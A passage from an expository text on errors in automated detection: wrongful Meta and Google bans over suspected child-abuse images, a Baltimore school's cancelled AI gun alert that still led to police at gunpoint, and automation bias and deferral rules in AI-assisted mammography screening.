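Similar complaints about Meta's Instagram and Facebook spread in 2025. More than 500 people told the BBC about bans they considered mistaken, many for alleged child sexual exploitation, according to BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police*. One was a former teacher from London whom the BBC calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May, and the BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed and upheld the ban in June. Instagram apologised and restored his account at the end of July, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case.

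Meta did not tell another user, a 21-year-old in Texas, which post had broken its rules. She wondered whether the software had mistaken her and a friend of the same age for children in a picture of them in bikini tops.

Meta admitted in June that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. In ABC7 News' *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored*, a spokesperson said people could appeal if they thought Meta had made a mistake. One user in that report appealed, and Meta banned them permanently within about half an hour. Both broadcasters found that Meta restored accounts after they asked about them.

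These complaints do not provide an error rate. Some of the people who complained may have broken the rules, and others who did nothing wrong may have kept quiet because the accusation is so damaging. But under Meta's rules, one mistake can affect several accounts. Meta (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that in early 2025 it removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for sexualised comments or requests, and another 500,000 accounts linked to them. In July 2025 it also began to allow bans for liking or saving child-abuse content, as Schneider (2025) noted in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*. If Meta's software mislabels a family picture, relatives who liked it could be banned too.

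### What investigators say about the reports

Police have also complained about the companies' tips. At a trial in New Mexico in February 2026, NCMEC's Fallon McNulty testified that about two-thirds of the US task forces on internet crimes against children had at one time declined Meta's tips because they were poor quality. McNulty had seen improvement over the past two years or so, according to Hughes (2026), in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*. State officials described many of the tips as "trash". Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, replied that federal law had caused the over-reporting, according to Hughes and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*.

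A report can be poor without being a false alarm. McNulty described memes that Meta reported repeatedly. She also described reports on hacked accounts that identified only the original owner, which could lead police to an innocent person even when the image was abusive.

NCMEC gave the Senate a longer list of complaints in March 2026, summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). NCMEC said that TikTok and Discord had routinely reported material unrelated to child exploitation, and that only 4% of the reports from the dating app Grindr included a location. It also complained of false positives from Meta's "adult classifier", which looks for users who lie about their age.

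Meta replied that its age classifier had been in use for years, but acknowledged a problem with how it presented the results. Police had told Meta that its reports did not adequately explain why it thought an apparent adult was a minor, so officers could not persuade judges to approve requests for records. Since December 2025 Meta has marked reports in which the classifier is the only sign that the user is a minor. Officers can now see what the claim is based on, though the mark does not make the classifier more accurate. In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies he had questioned, including Meta, had significantly improved their reports.

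### What scanning finds

Scanning also exposes people nobody had reported. The four files in Wilson's account led police to messages in which he offered to pay for the creation of new abuse images. In 2025 NCMEC flagged more than 53,000 reports as urgent for police, including cases of children in immediate danger, though some of the reports came from chats and other information rather than scanned images. McNulty has called Google's ability to find new images "an example of the system working as it should".

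Europe offers a rough test of what happens without scanning. A change in EU law prohibited voluntary scanning from December 2020 until lawmakers passed a temporary exemption, and reports about EU countries fell by about 58% in that period, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). The exemption expired in April 2026, but German police were still receiving more than 10,000 tips a month that June, as Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*. The earlier drop is evidence that scanning produces many reports, while the German figure suggests that a change in the law does not always stop them.

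The number of reports is a poor measure of how many children scanning protects. Fewer than half of the images companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique, and the two boys counted in the 2021 total had never been victims. But a classifier can be worth running even if only 8% of its flags are right. Without it, the company in the example would miss 900 abusive images, some of which might show a child nobody else knew was in danger. Much of the harm to innocent people comes from what companies and police do after an image is flagged.

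### Queues, context and a higher bar

Companies could keep classifier flags separate from hash matches all the way to the police, so that officers know whether the software matched a known picture or classified a new one. Classifier flags need more reviewers so that they can be checked quickly, because they are the most likely to be wrong and also the most likely to involve a child in current danger.

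The software that receives the reports also has to use the labels. In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC introduced a category for less serious reports that did not need to go directly to police, but a coding error at NCMEC sent those reports to police anyway. According to Meta, fixing the error in early 2026 reduced the number of reports reaching the taskforces by about 45%, not counting reports about abuse images.

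Reviewers could also get more context. Google now says that people review all newly identified abuse images before it acts, and that it may examine surrounding content and account data. The civil liberties group EFF objects to such broad searches, because Google's employees looked through Mark's entire collection of family photographs. A narrower search could begin with any messages sent with the picture. Asking the user for an explanation would be less intrusive, but it could prompt a real abuser to destroy evidence on other devices.

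Another option is to require more certainty before reporting someone to the police than before removing a picture. Let p be the probability that the image is abusive, B the harm of failing to report real abuse and C the harm of reporting an innocent person. Reporting does more good than harm if

$$pB > (1-p)\,C, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If failing to report real abuse is nine times as harmful as reporting an innocent person, the company should report a flagged picture when the chance that it shows abuse is above 10%. A classifier flag that is right 8% of the time falls just short of that threshold, while one that a reviewer has confirmed easily exceeds it. If the harm is 99 times as great, the threshold falls to 1% and the company should report every flag. People who disagree about how much to report may therefore agree about the classifier's accuracy and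 differ only on this ratio. Removing one picture harms an innocent user much less than a police report does, so the threshold for removal can be lower.

US law makes it hard for companies to apply such a rule. Once they know of an apparent violation, they have to report it, and the penalties for not reporting encourage them to report doubtful cases too. They have more freedom to decide what happens to the user's account. Google says it may now give a warning or restrict some services instead of closing the whole account. If it had blocked only Mark's photo storage, Hillard could have reached him by phone.

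### Appeals that can restore an account

Google announced changes to its appeals process in late 2022. It now tells users more about why it closed an account and considers up to two appeals. But the following September Jennifer Watkins, who lives in Australia, lost her account after her seven-year-old son uploaded a video of his bare bottom on a dare. Google rejected her repeated appeals, then restored the account a day after a Times reporter asked about it. A mother in Colorado had waited four months in a similar case and also got her account back only after the Times contacted Google, according to *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023) on Michael Tsai's blog.

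Sometimes a company misjudges a user even though its software has classified the image correctly. A developer named Mark Russo uploaded a widely used research dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation but could not get into his accounts for months, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. Reviewing the images again would only have confirmed the first decision, so his appeal needed a reviewer who would consider how he came to have them.

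Reporters probably succeeded where users failed because their questions reached someone with the authority to reconsider. An appeals process could give every user the same chance by sending their explanation and any documents to a reviewer who has not seen the earlier verdict and can restore the account. If the police find that no crime occurred, this review should happen automatically. The company could still refuse to restore the account, since it may prohibit more than the law does, but it should then have to say which rule the user broke.

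Hessick suspects that Google finds it easier to refuse service to these parents than to decide which pictures of children are appropriate. If so, a company may keep some bans in place whatever the appeal shows. After removing any illegal images, it could still return the person's other files, as the digital archivist Jason Scott thinks the law should require.

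## A school gun alarm that was cancelled and still acted on

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers pointed guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old waiting for a lift home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. They handcuffed and searched him but found only a crisp packet, which the school's camera system had flagged as a possible gun. School officials had recognised the mistake within two minutes and cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

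### From the camera to the police

The district uses Gun Detect, a program made by the Virginia company Omnilert. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) described the plan to run it on 7,000 cameras as the country's largest deployment of such software. The program searches images from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like guns and estimates how likely a threat is. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that detections above a threshold go to Omnilert's monitoring staff. If the staff confirm a detection, the school system receives the image, a short video and the camera's location.

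The district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says that principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes". At Kenwood the alert went to five people in the school system and ten in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of a state inspector general's report. The principal therefore had the picture before the safety staff had judged it.

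The district's record gives these times:

| Time | What happened | What the person acting had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert | An image that its monitoring staff thought showed a gun |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative cancelled it | The alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct | The alert, but not the cancellation |
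| 7:23 | The first officer arrived | A report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The principal, Kate Smith, had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in another text, and the inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook it. Smith said she noticed it only after watching the video, trying to contact the safety staff and speaking to police, who told her officers had already cleared the grounds. It is unclear whether she tried the safety staff before or after she reported the alert.

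By the time the report reached the first officer, it described a person with a weapon rather than a computer's guess about a picture. Robert Dillon's face match similarly lost its context as it passed between agencies. But in the school case, the police department already had the correction, because its own representative had helped cancel the alert.

### Whether the system worked as intended

Omnilert's spokesman, Blake Mitchell, told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the packet's colouring and the way Allen held it made it look like a gun. The inspector general said the system had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, and had not detected the crisp packet itself as a threat. Allen was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface played a part. These accounts are compatible, and the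 alarm was false under all of them.

People who saw the picture disagreed about it. Mitchell said it looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew what it was. Allen, whom police showed the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several officers at the scene also thought it looked more like a bag. They had already searched Allen by then, so hindsight may have helped them, but the safety staff had rejected the alert without hindsight. The software's classification may have influenced Omnilert's monitors and Smith, as labels influenced the volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment with faces. Omnilert has declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot judge how understandable the mistake was.

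Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that the company told CNN "the process functioned as intended". The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also said that the program had worked as it should by raising an alert for people to check. That fairly describes the first two minutes. A detector sensitive enough to catch most guns will flag some harmless objects, and the human review exists to reject them.

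But the review was meant to keep police from confronting a student who had no gun, so the process did not end with the cancellation. Izzy Patoka, a county councilman, said "Clearly there is a failure here", according to ArcaMax. His colleague Julian Jones, a former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that very bad events usually have "multiple failure points". One at Kenwood was that the staff did not know the rules well. The district's spokesperson first said that Smith had followed protocol by alerting the school's officer, then said that principals should work with the central safety office. The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it gave the inspector general no attendance logs to prove it.

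Omnilert's review also failed, because its staff passed the picture on. ZeroEyes, a competitor, sends alerts to schools and local authorities after its own staff verify them, according to Fortune (2024). That check helps only if they judge the picture correctly. At Kenwood, the second review, by people outside the company, caught the error.

### How to withdraw an alert

A cancellation has to reach everyone who might act on the alert, including people who heard about it from someone else. Sending it to the original recipients was not enough at Kenwood. Smith had the cancellation on her phone, but the video she was looking at didn't show that the alert was over.

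The status should therefore appear on the alert itself. The page behind the link could show "cancelled at 7:06" across the video, even for someone who already had it open. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. An app can update an alert on the screen but not a screenshot of it. Smith sent the school's officer a screenshot, which the officer forwarded to the police, according to *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's page about the lawsuit it has brought for Allen and three friends. If every image carried an alert number and an instruction to check its current status, anyone who received a screenshot could at least find out whether the alert was still active.

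The sender also needs to know that people have seen the cancellation. The software could ask each person who opened the alert to acknowledge the cancellation, and the safety office could phone anyone who had not done so within a minute. If all 15 recipients had to acknowledge every cancellation, they would probably soon learn to tap the button without reading.

The Lawyers' Committee recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. This would probably have been the most reliable fix at Kenwood, since it would have worked even though Smith missed the text. The precinct would need the same access, because the school's officer called there. Six minutes passed between Smith's report and the first officer's arrival, so there was also time to correct the call by radio.

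Charles County, also in Maryland, avoids much of the problem by sending Omnilert alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its head of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. In most cases his team can send the principal a picture and ask who the student is. At Kenwood this arrangement would have kept the alert from Smith. If the gun had been real, it would also have delayed her warning by about two minutes, which she could have used to lock doors. Baltimore County's spokesperson pointed out that her district is much larger, but a larger district could hire more reviewers.

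A cancellation can also be wrong. The Lawyers' Committee wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides one. That requirement makes sense for a principal who has seen only the picture, but it shouldn't apply to someone who can see a gun in the corridor.

Public warning systems have had similar weaknesses. In 2018 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had little control over how states sent and cancelled alerts. Harris (2018), in *DHS OIG Report Underscores FEMA's Oversight on Alert & Warning System*, adds that FEMA did not adequately require alert software to have the functions it should.

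### Retraining, a second alarm and a lawsuit

After its review, the district promised annual reminders about the alert process and told principals to take any concerns directly to a senior safety or schools official. Police said they would remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. The inspector general recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts, and the district said it would adopt the recommendations. Telling principals to contact a senior official helps only if that official answers, and Smith said she had tried to contact the safety staff.

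On 7 November, two days after a staff safety meeting, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025). WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reported that students were moved while officers searched the school and found no weapon. If the safety staff had validated that alert, better cancellation messages would not have helped, because nobody would have had a reason to cancel it until the search was over.

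On 17 November 2026 Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. They allege that officers ordered all four to their knees at gunpoint, handcuffed them and searched them. They want damages and a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. In the complaint, they accuse school officials of deploying the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). That accusation is overstated, because the district had a protocol and its safety staff followed it. The narrower complaint, that nothing ensured the cancellation would stop a police response, fits the timeline better. The district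 still defends the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

### What the alert figures can and cannot show

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the software's detections. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to police. This means fewer than one in 2,500 detections required a call.

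The Baltimore Banner reports that staff received "thousands" of alerts. If the number was 3,000, Omnilert's staff would have looked at about 75,000 detections, or roughly 100 a day, and fewer than 30 alerts in two years would have needed the police. Across the district's 165 schools, each principal would have received about nine alerts a year on average, and could work for more than a decade without seeing one that needed a police response. A principal with so little practice is poorly prepared to judge an alarming picture alone.

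The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that this goes beyond the inspector general's finding, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Stoddard said there had been no false positives in Charles County, but he also described contacting parents about toy weapons, so he presumably counts an alert about a toy gun as correct. That is reasonable when judging how well the software recognizes gun-shaped objects, but less reasonable when deciding how often police should come.

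According to the lawsuit, the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a gun. One mistake does not prove that such scores are badly calibrated, but Omnilert and the district could check them against past detections, counting replicas separately. If most detections that scored about 90% turned out to be objects such as phones and crisp packets, the score would mislead a principal.

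The same records could help settle whether racial bias played a part. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects it did. The inspector general found no bias, on the grounds that the software detects objects and does not use race. But software that never receives race as an input can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for instance if it is worse at distinguishing a dark object from a dark hand than from a light one. Comparing false alarms across groups of students would test this, and the comparison should include the decisions of Omnilert's monitors.

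These figures don't show how many guns the cameras missed. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante. The school's Omnilert software did not detect the gun. A district spokesperson said the gunman was too far from the cameras for an "accurate read", according to AI Directory. An injured student sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that it had not properly disclosed how distance, lighting, camera placement and weapon visibility limit detection. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* notes that this claim could succeed even if the software worked as designed.

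When a camera's image is too poor for the software to detect a gun, the software normally sends no alert, just as it would for an empty corridor. It could instead report when a scene is too dark or people are too far away, as Google's eye-screening program reports photographs it can't grade. Schools would then know where their blind spots were, but the warnings might become one more set of messages that staff ignore.

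To estimate how often a system misses guns, testers could carry replicas past a school's cameras while the building is empty, varying the distance and lighting and partly hiding some of the replicas. Without such a test, a district can't tell whether a system that raises few alarms is accurate or is missing guns. Districts can count false alarms from field records. San José published results for a different technology, Flock Safety's gunshot-detecting microphones. In the first four months, the city confirmed 50% of the alerts as gunfire and 34% as false, Northeastern University reports. After the company recalibrated the sensors, those shares changed to 81% and 7%. These figures leave out shots that the microphones missed. No federal agency tracks even the number of AI weapons detectors in use in US schools, according to *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026).

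### Two minutes against an armed response

Making detectors less sensitive can reduce false alarms but risks missing weapons, as the school safety consultant Kenneth Trump told Blad. Most people would accept many false alarms to stop one shooting. Baltimore County officials showed Jones cases in which he said Omnilert had helped to "prevent bad outcomes", but he gave no details.

How many false alarms a school should accept depends on how much harm each one does. A false alarm that only wastes a minute of a reviewer's time is trivial. But when police responded to the one about Allen, he thought he might die, and he later went into therapy. An officer who expects a gun could also shoot a student who moves suddenly. Checking alerts before police arrive lets a school keep a sensitive detector without exposing students to that danger every time it is wrong.

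The check takes time, which matters if the gun is real. Suppose one alert in 100 shows a real gun, and a two-minute review catches 90% of the false ones. For every 100 alerts, the review prevents about 89 armed responses to harmless students and delays one response to a real gun by two minutes. In a shooting, people could die during those two minutes. Reviewers will also make mistakes. If they cancel one in 20 of the alerts that show a real gun, they will cancel one such alert for every 2,000 alerts overall.

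Police could avoid the delay by setting off at once and treating the alert as unverified until the review is finished. At Kenwood, the safety staff took two minutes to review the alert, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report, so the officer could have been told of the cancellation on the way. But with 3,000 alerts in two years, police would make about four trips a day across the district, nearly all of them unnecessary. A district might send police before the review is finished only for alerts that its reviewers cannot settle quickly.

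The Lawyers' Committee argues that police should know when a call began with an AI alert, and that the alert alone should not justify stopping or searching anyone. If the committee's account of the forwarded screenshot is right, the police department had the picture before the first officer reached the school. The officers who thought the picture showed something more like a bag said so after they had handcuffed and searched Allen.

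## Which breast scans a model should leave to a radiologist

The principal at Kenwood High School had little practice at judging a picture of a possible gun. Radiologists in breast screening do a similar task every day, checking a computer's answer against an image, but wrong answers mislead them too. One remedy is deferral, in which the model classifies only the scans it handles well and radiologists read the rest without seeing its output. Deferral requires knowing which scans the model handles well, and a new X-ray machine can change which ones those are.

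### What a wrong suggestion does to a radiologist

Radiologists grade mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which helps determine the patient's next step. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

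| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the five most experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of those mammograms. They averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

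The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these percentages to clinics, because the system was simulated and was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. In practice, each mistake could have a smaller effect if users lost trust in a product that erred so often, or a larger effect if a product rarely erred and earned more trust than this one did.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested readers on real mistakes made by a commercial product. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without the software and again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity (the share they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. An eye tracker recorded only a small drop in fixations on these scans, from 0.47 to 0.44 a second, so much of the loss probably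 came from how the readers judged what they saw.

The software's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy scans that it had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity (the share they cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such scan. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the software. The software had marked three areas and scored them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. It displays every area that scores at least 10, and readers may have taken a low score as reassurance.

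Everyone read the scans alone first, so the study can't fully separate the software's effect from that of a second look. Also, two-thirds of the women in the test had cancer, compared with about one in a hundred in ordinary screening. But a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, also found that experienced doctors can resist false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans in question as unremarkable without AI, but 23% when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases.

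The NHS readers coped with false alarms but not with missed cancers, which are the more dangerous mistake. This may be because a doctor can look at a marked spot and dismiss it, but has no hint of where to look on a scan without marks.

### Letting the model answer only the surest scans

Two numbers describe how well a deferral rule works. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

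$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i} g_i\, e_i}{\sum_{i} g_i}$$

Here n is the number of scans, g_i is 1 if the model answers scan i and 0 if it defers, and e_i is 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Suppose a model would be wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans. If it classifies only the 800 with the highest confidence scores and gets eight of them wrong, its coverage (the share of scans it classifies) is 80% and its selective risk (its error rate on those scans) is 1%. The other 200 go to radiologists. The model would have got 42 of those wrong, or 21%.

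Whether patients benefit depends on how accurately the radiologists read the 200 scans. If they misread 10%, the total is 28 mistakes instead of 50. If the scans are hard for people too and the radiologists misread 25%, the total is 58, and the hospital would have done better to let the model read every scan.

A low selective risk can also hide missed cancers. If eight of the 1,000 women have cancer, the model's eight mistakes could all be false alarms, or the model could have missed every cancer. A screening programme therefore needs separate error rates for women with and without cancer.

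Developers can also train a model to defer. *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2021) compared versions of this approach with and without information about the model's uncertainty. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the version with uncertainty information deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the version without it. Both reached the same F1 score, a measure that penalises missed cases and false alarms.

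### Errors that no cut-off removes

Now suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the model misreads 40 more of the 800 scans it answers because of the new images. Suppose also that its confidence is as high for these wrong answers as for its right ones.

| | Scans answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| New scanner, same cut-off | 800 | 48 | 6% |
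| New scanner, stricter cut-off | 400 | At least 20 | At least 5% |

Coverage is still 80%, so the radiologists can't tell from their workload that anything has changed. If the hospital finds out and raises the cut-off until the model answers only 400 scans, about half of the new errors remain, because these errors are spread evenly among the confident answers. Radiologists then read three times as many scans as before, and the model's answers are still at least five times as likely to be wrong. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might catch the new scanner's images, but it would have the weaknesses already described for retinal photographs.

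### How CoDoC chooses between the model and the doctor

A confidence cut-off also ignores how good the doctors are. A Google-led team tried to account for both in a system called CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and a version of the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC uses only the diagnostic model's score, so it works with a finished model that nobody is allowed to alter.

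To set up CoDoC, a hospital collects past cases and records the model's score, the doctor's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. For breast cancer, biopsies and years of follow-up establish whether the patient had it. CoDoC then estimates how common each score is among the cancers that doctors caught, the cancers they missed, the healthy women they recalled for more tests and the healthy women they cleared. It smooths these estimates so that a few unusual cases do not determine the rule.

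The hospital also chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity, leaving 1 − λ for specificity. If the model would flag a scan with score z, the doctor can change the outcome only by clearing the woman. Deferring is then better if

$$(1-\lambda)\,P(z,\ \text{doctor clears} \mid \text{healthy}) > \lambda\,P(z,\ \text{doctor clears} \mid \text{cancer})$$

If the model would clear the scan, the doctor can change the outcome only by recalling her, and deferring is better if

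$$\lambda\,P(z,\ \text{doctor recalls} \mid \text{cancer}) > (1-\lambda)\,P(z,\ \text{doctor recalls} \mid \text{healthy})$$

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 past scans, 100 are from women with cancer, and CoDoC gives equal weight to the percentage of healthy women that doctors cleared and the percentage of cancers they missed. In one range of scores that the model would flag, doctors cleared 300 healthy women and missed one cancer. That is 3% of the healthy women and 1% of the cancers, so CoDoC sends scans in this range to a doctor. In a higher range, doctors cleared 40 healthy women and missed two cancers, or 0.4% and 2%, so CoDoC uses the model's answer. Equal weights make one missed cancer count as much as 99 false alarms in this example, so choosing λ is as much a medical decision as a technical one.

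When CoDoC defers, the doctors read the scan without AI. This avoids the influence that Dratsch and colleagues measured, at least for the scans that doctors see.

For British screening, the team had 60,755 past cases, including 1,198 cancers. It fitted the rule on about a fifth of the cases and used the rest to choose settings such as the amount of smoothing. It then tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 other women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements.

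| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than two readers, with the same number of cancers found. The specificities in the table imply a smaller cut of about a fifth, from 3.9% of healthy women recalled to 3.1%. The number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

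Deferral does not always help. The team also tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using records from 23,954 people in Dhaka. It reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of them. For the two best programs it made no significant difference, even when the researchers trained it on the same cases they tested it on. Either the doctors could add too little to those programs' readings, or the programs' scores did not indicate when they could.

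CoDoC also worked after a move to an American screening centre, where the underlying model was less accurate. Once the team had refitted the rule with local cases, CoDoC did better than either the model or the radiologists there. That is encouraging for a planned move to a new hospital. But a hospital that has just replaced a scanner has no cases from the new machine with known outcomes, and it can take years to learn which women had a cancer that everybody missed.

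All of these results come from simulations on old records, in a setting that Google DeepMind (2023) called "hypothetical". No woman's care depended on CoDoC. Doctors who know they are getting only the difficult scans may read them differently from the doctors in the records. A system that needs 0.7 readings per woman must also clear some women whose scans nobody has looked at, so no one could catch a confident mistake.

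### One reader or two in Sweden

Researchers at Lund University gave a model a more limited role in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial with real patients. The model's output determined how many radiologists read each scan, but at least one always did.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

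The reduction in readings follows almost directly from that rule. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the version used in MASAI on 117,709 Norwegian examinations, and it gave 10.1% of them a score of 10. If a tenth of women get two readings and the rest get one, 100 women need about 110 readings instead of 200. That is 45% fewer, close to the 44% reduction MASAI reported.

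Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial, as cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

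| | AI-supported screening | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 82 interval cancers, 12% fewer than the 93 in the other group. Chance could explain this difference, though the news site ecancer reported it as a reduction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did.

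Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced later or not at all. Early detection can save lives, but it also leads to needless treatment of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next rounds of screening should give better evidence.

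The trial can't show whether the improvement came from choosing the number of readers or from marking suspicious areas. A wrong low score poses the greatest risk to a radiologist who reads alone, since no colleague will look at the scan. In the Norwegian data, the MASAI version scored 95 of the 737 screen-detected cancers below 10. Under the Swedish rule, only one radiologist would have read each of those scans.

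A newer version gave 58 of those 95 cancers a score of 10. Two Norwegian radiologists had originally read these 58 without AI, and in 23 cases only one of them had noticed anything. A single reader picked at random would probably have missed about half of those 23, though the program's marks might have drawn attention to some.

The new version was better overall, but it lowered the scores of 11 other cancers from 10 to 9 or less. An update can therefore improve a programme's average performance while moving some women with cancer from two readers to one.

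### When the scanner or its software changes

Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* quotes the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, as saying there is "a rather low bar to get started", because hospitals mainly have to connect the software to their existing systems. British experience suggests that setting the threshold is harder than connecting the software.

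Researchers in north-east Scotland ran a commercial program on mammograms from 55,916 past screening visits. With the developer's standard threshold, it would have recalled 48% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5%. The developer calculated a new threshold from local scans, but recalls still jumped for each of four mammography machines when that machine's own software was upgraded, on a different date for each. The program's monthly recall rate would have been between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% afterwards. Nobody had changed the program, and the human readers' recall rate hardly moved. With a separate threshold for each version of the machine software, the program's overall recall rate was 13%, still more than twice that of the first human reader.

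Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found a similar effect with Google's program, which flagged 10.9% of scans from one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3% of those from its older one. Yet on 115,973 past mammograms, the program caught more cancers than the first human reader (54% against 44%, counting those that appeared up to 39 months later), with slightly lower specificity.

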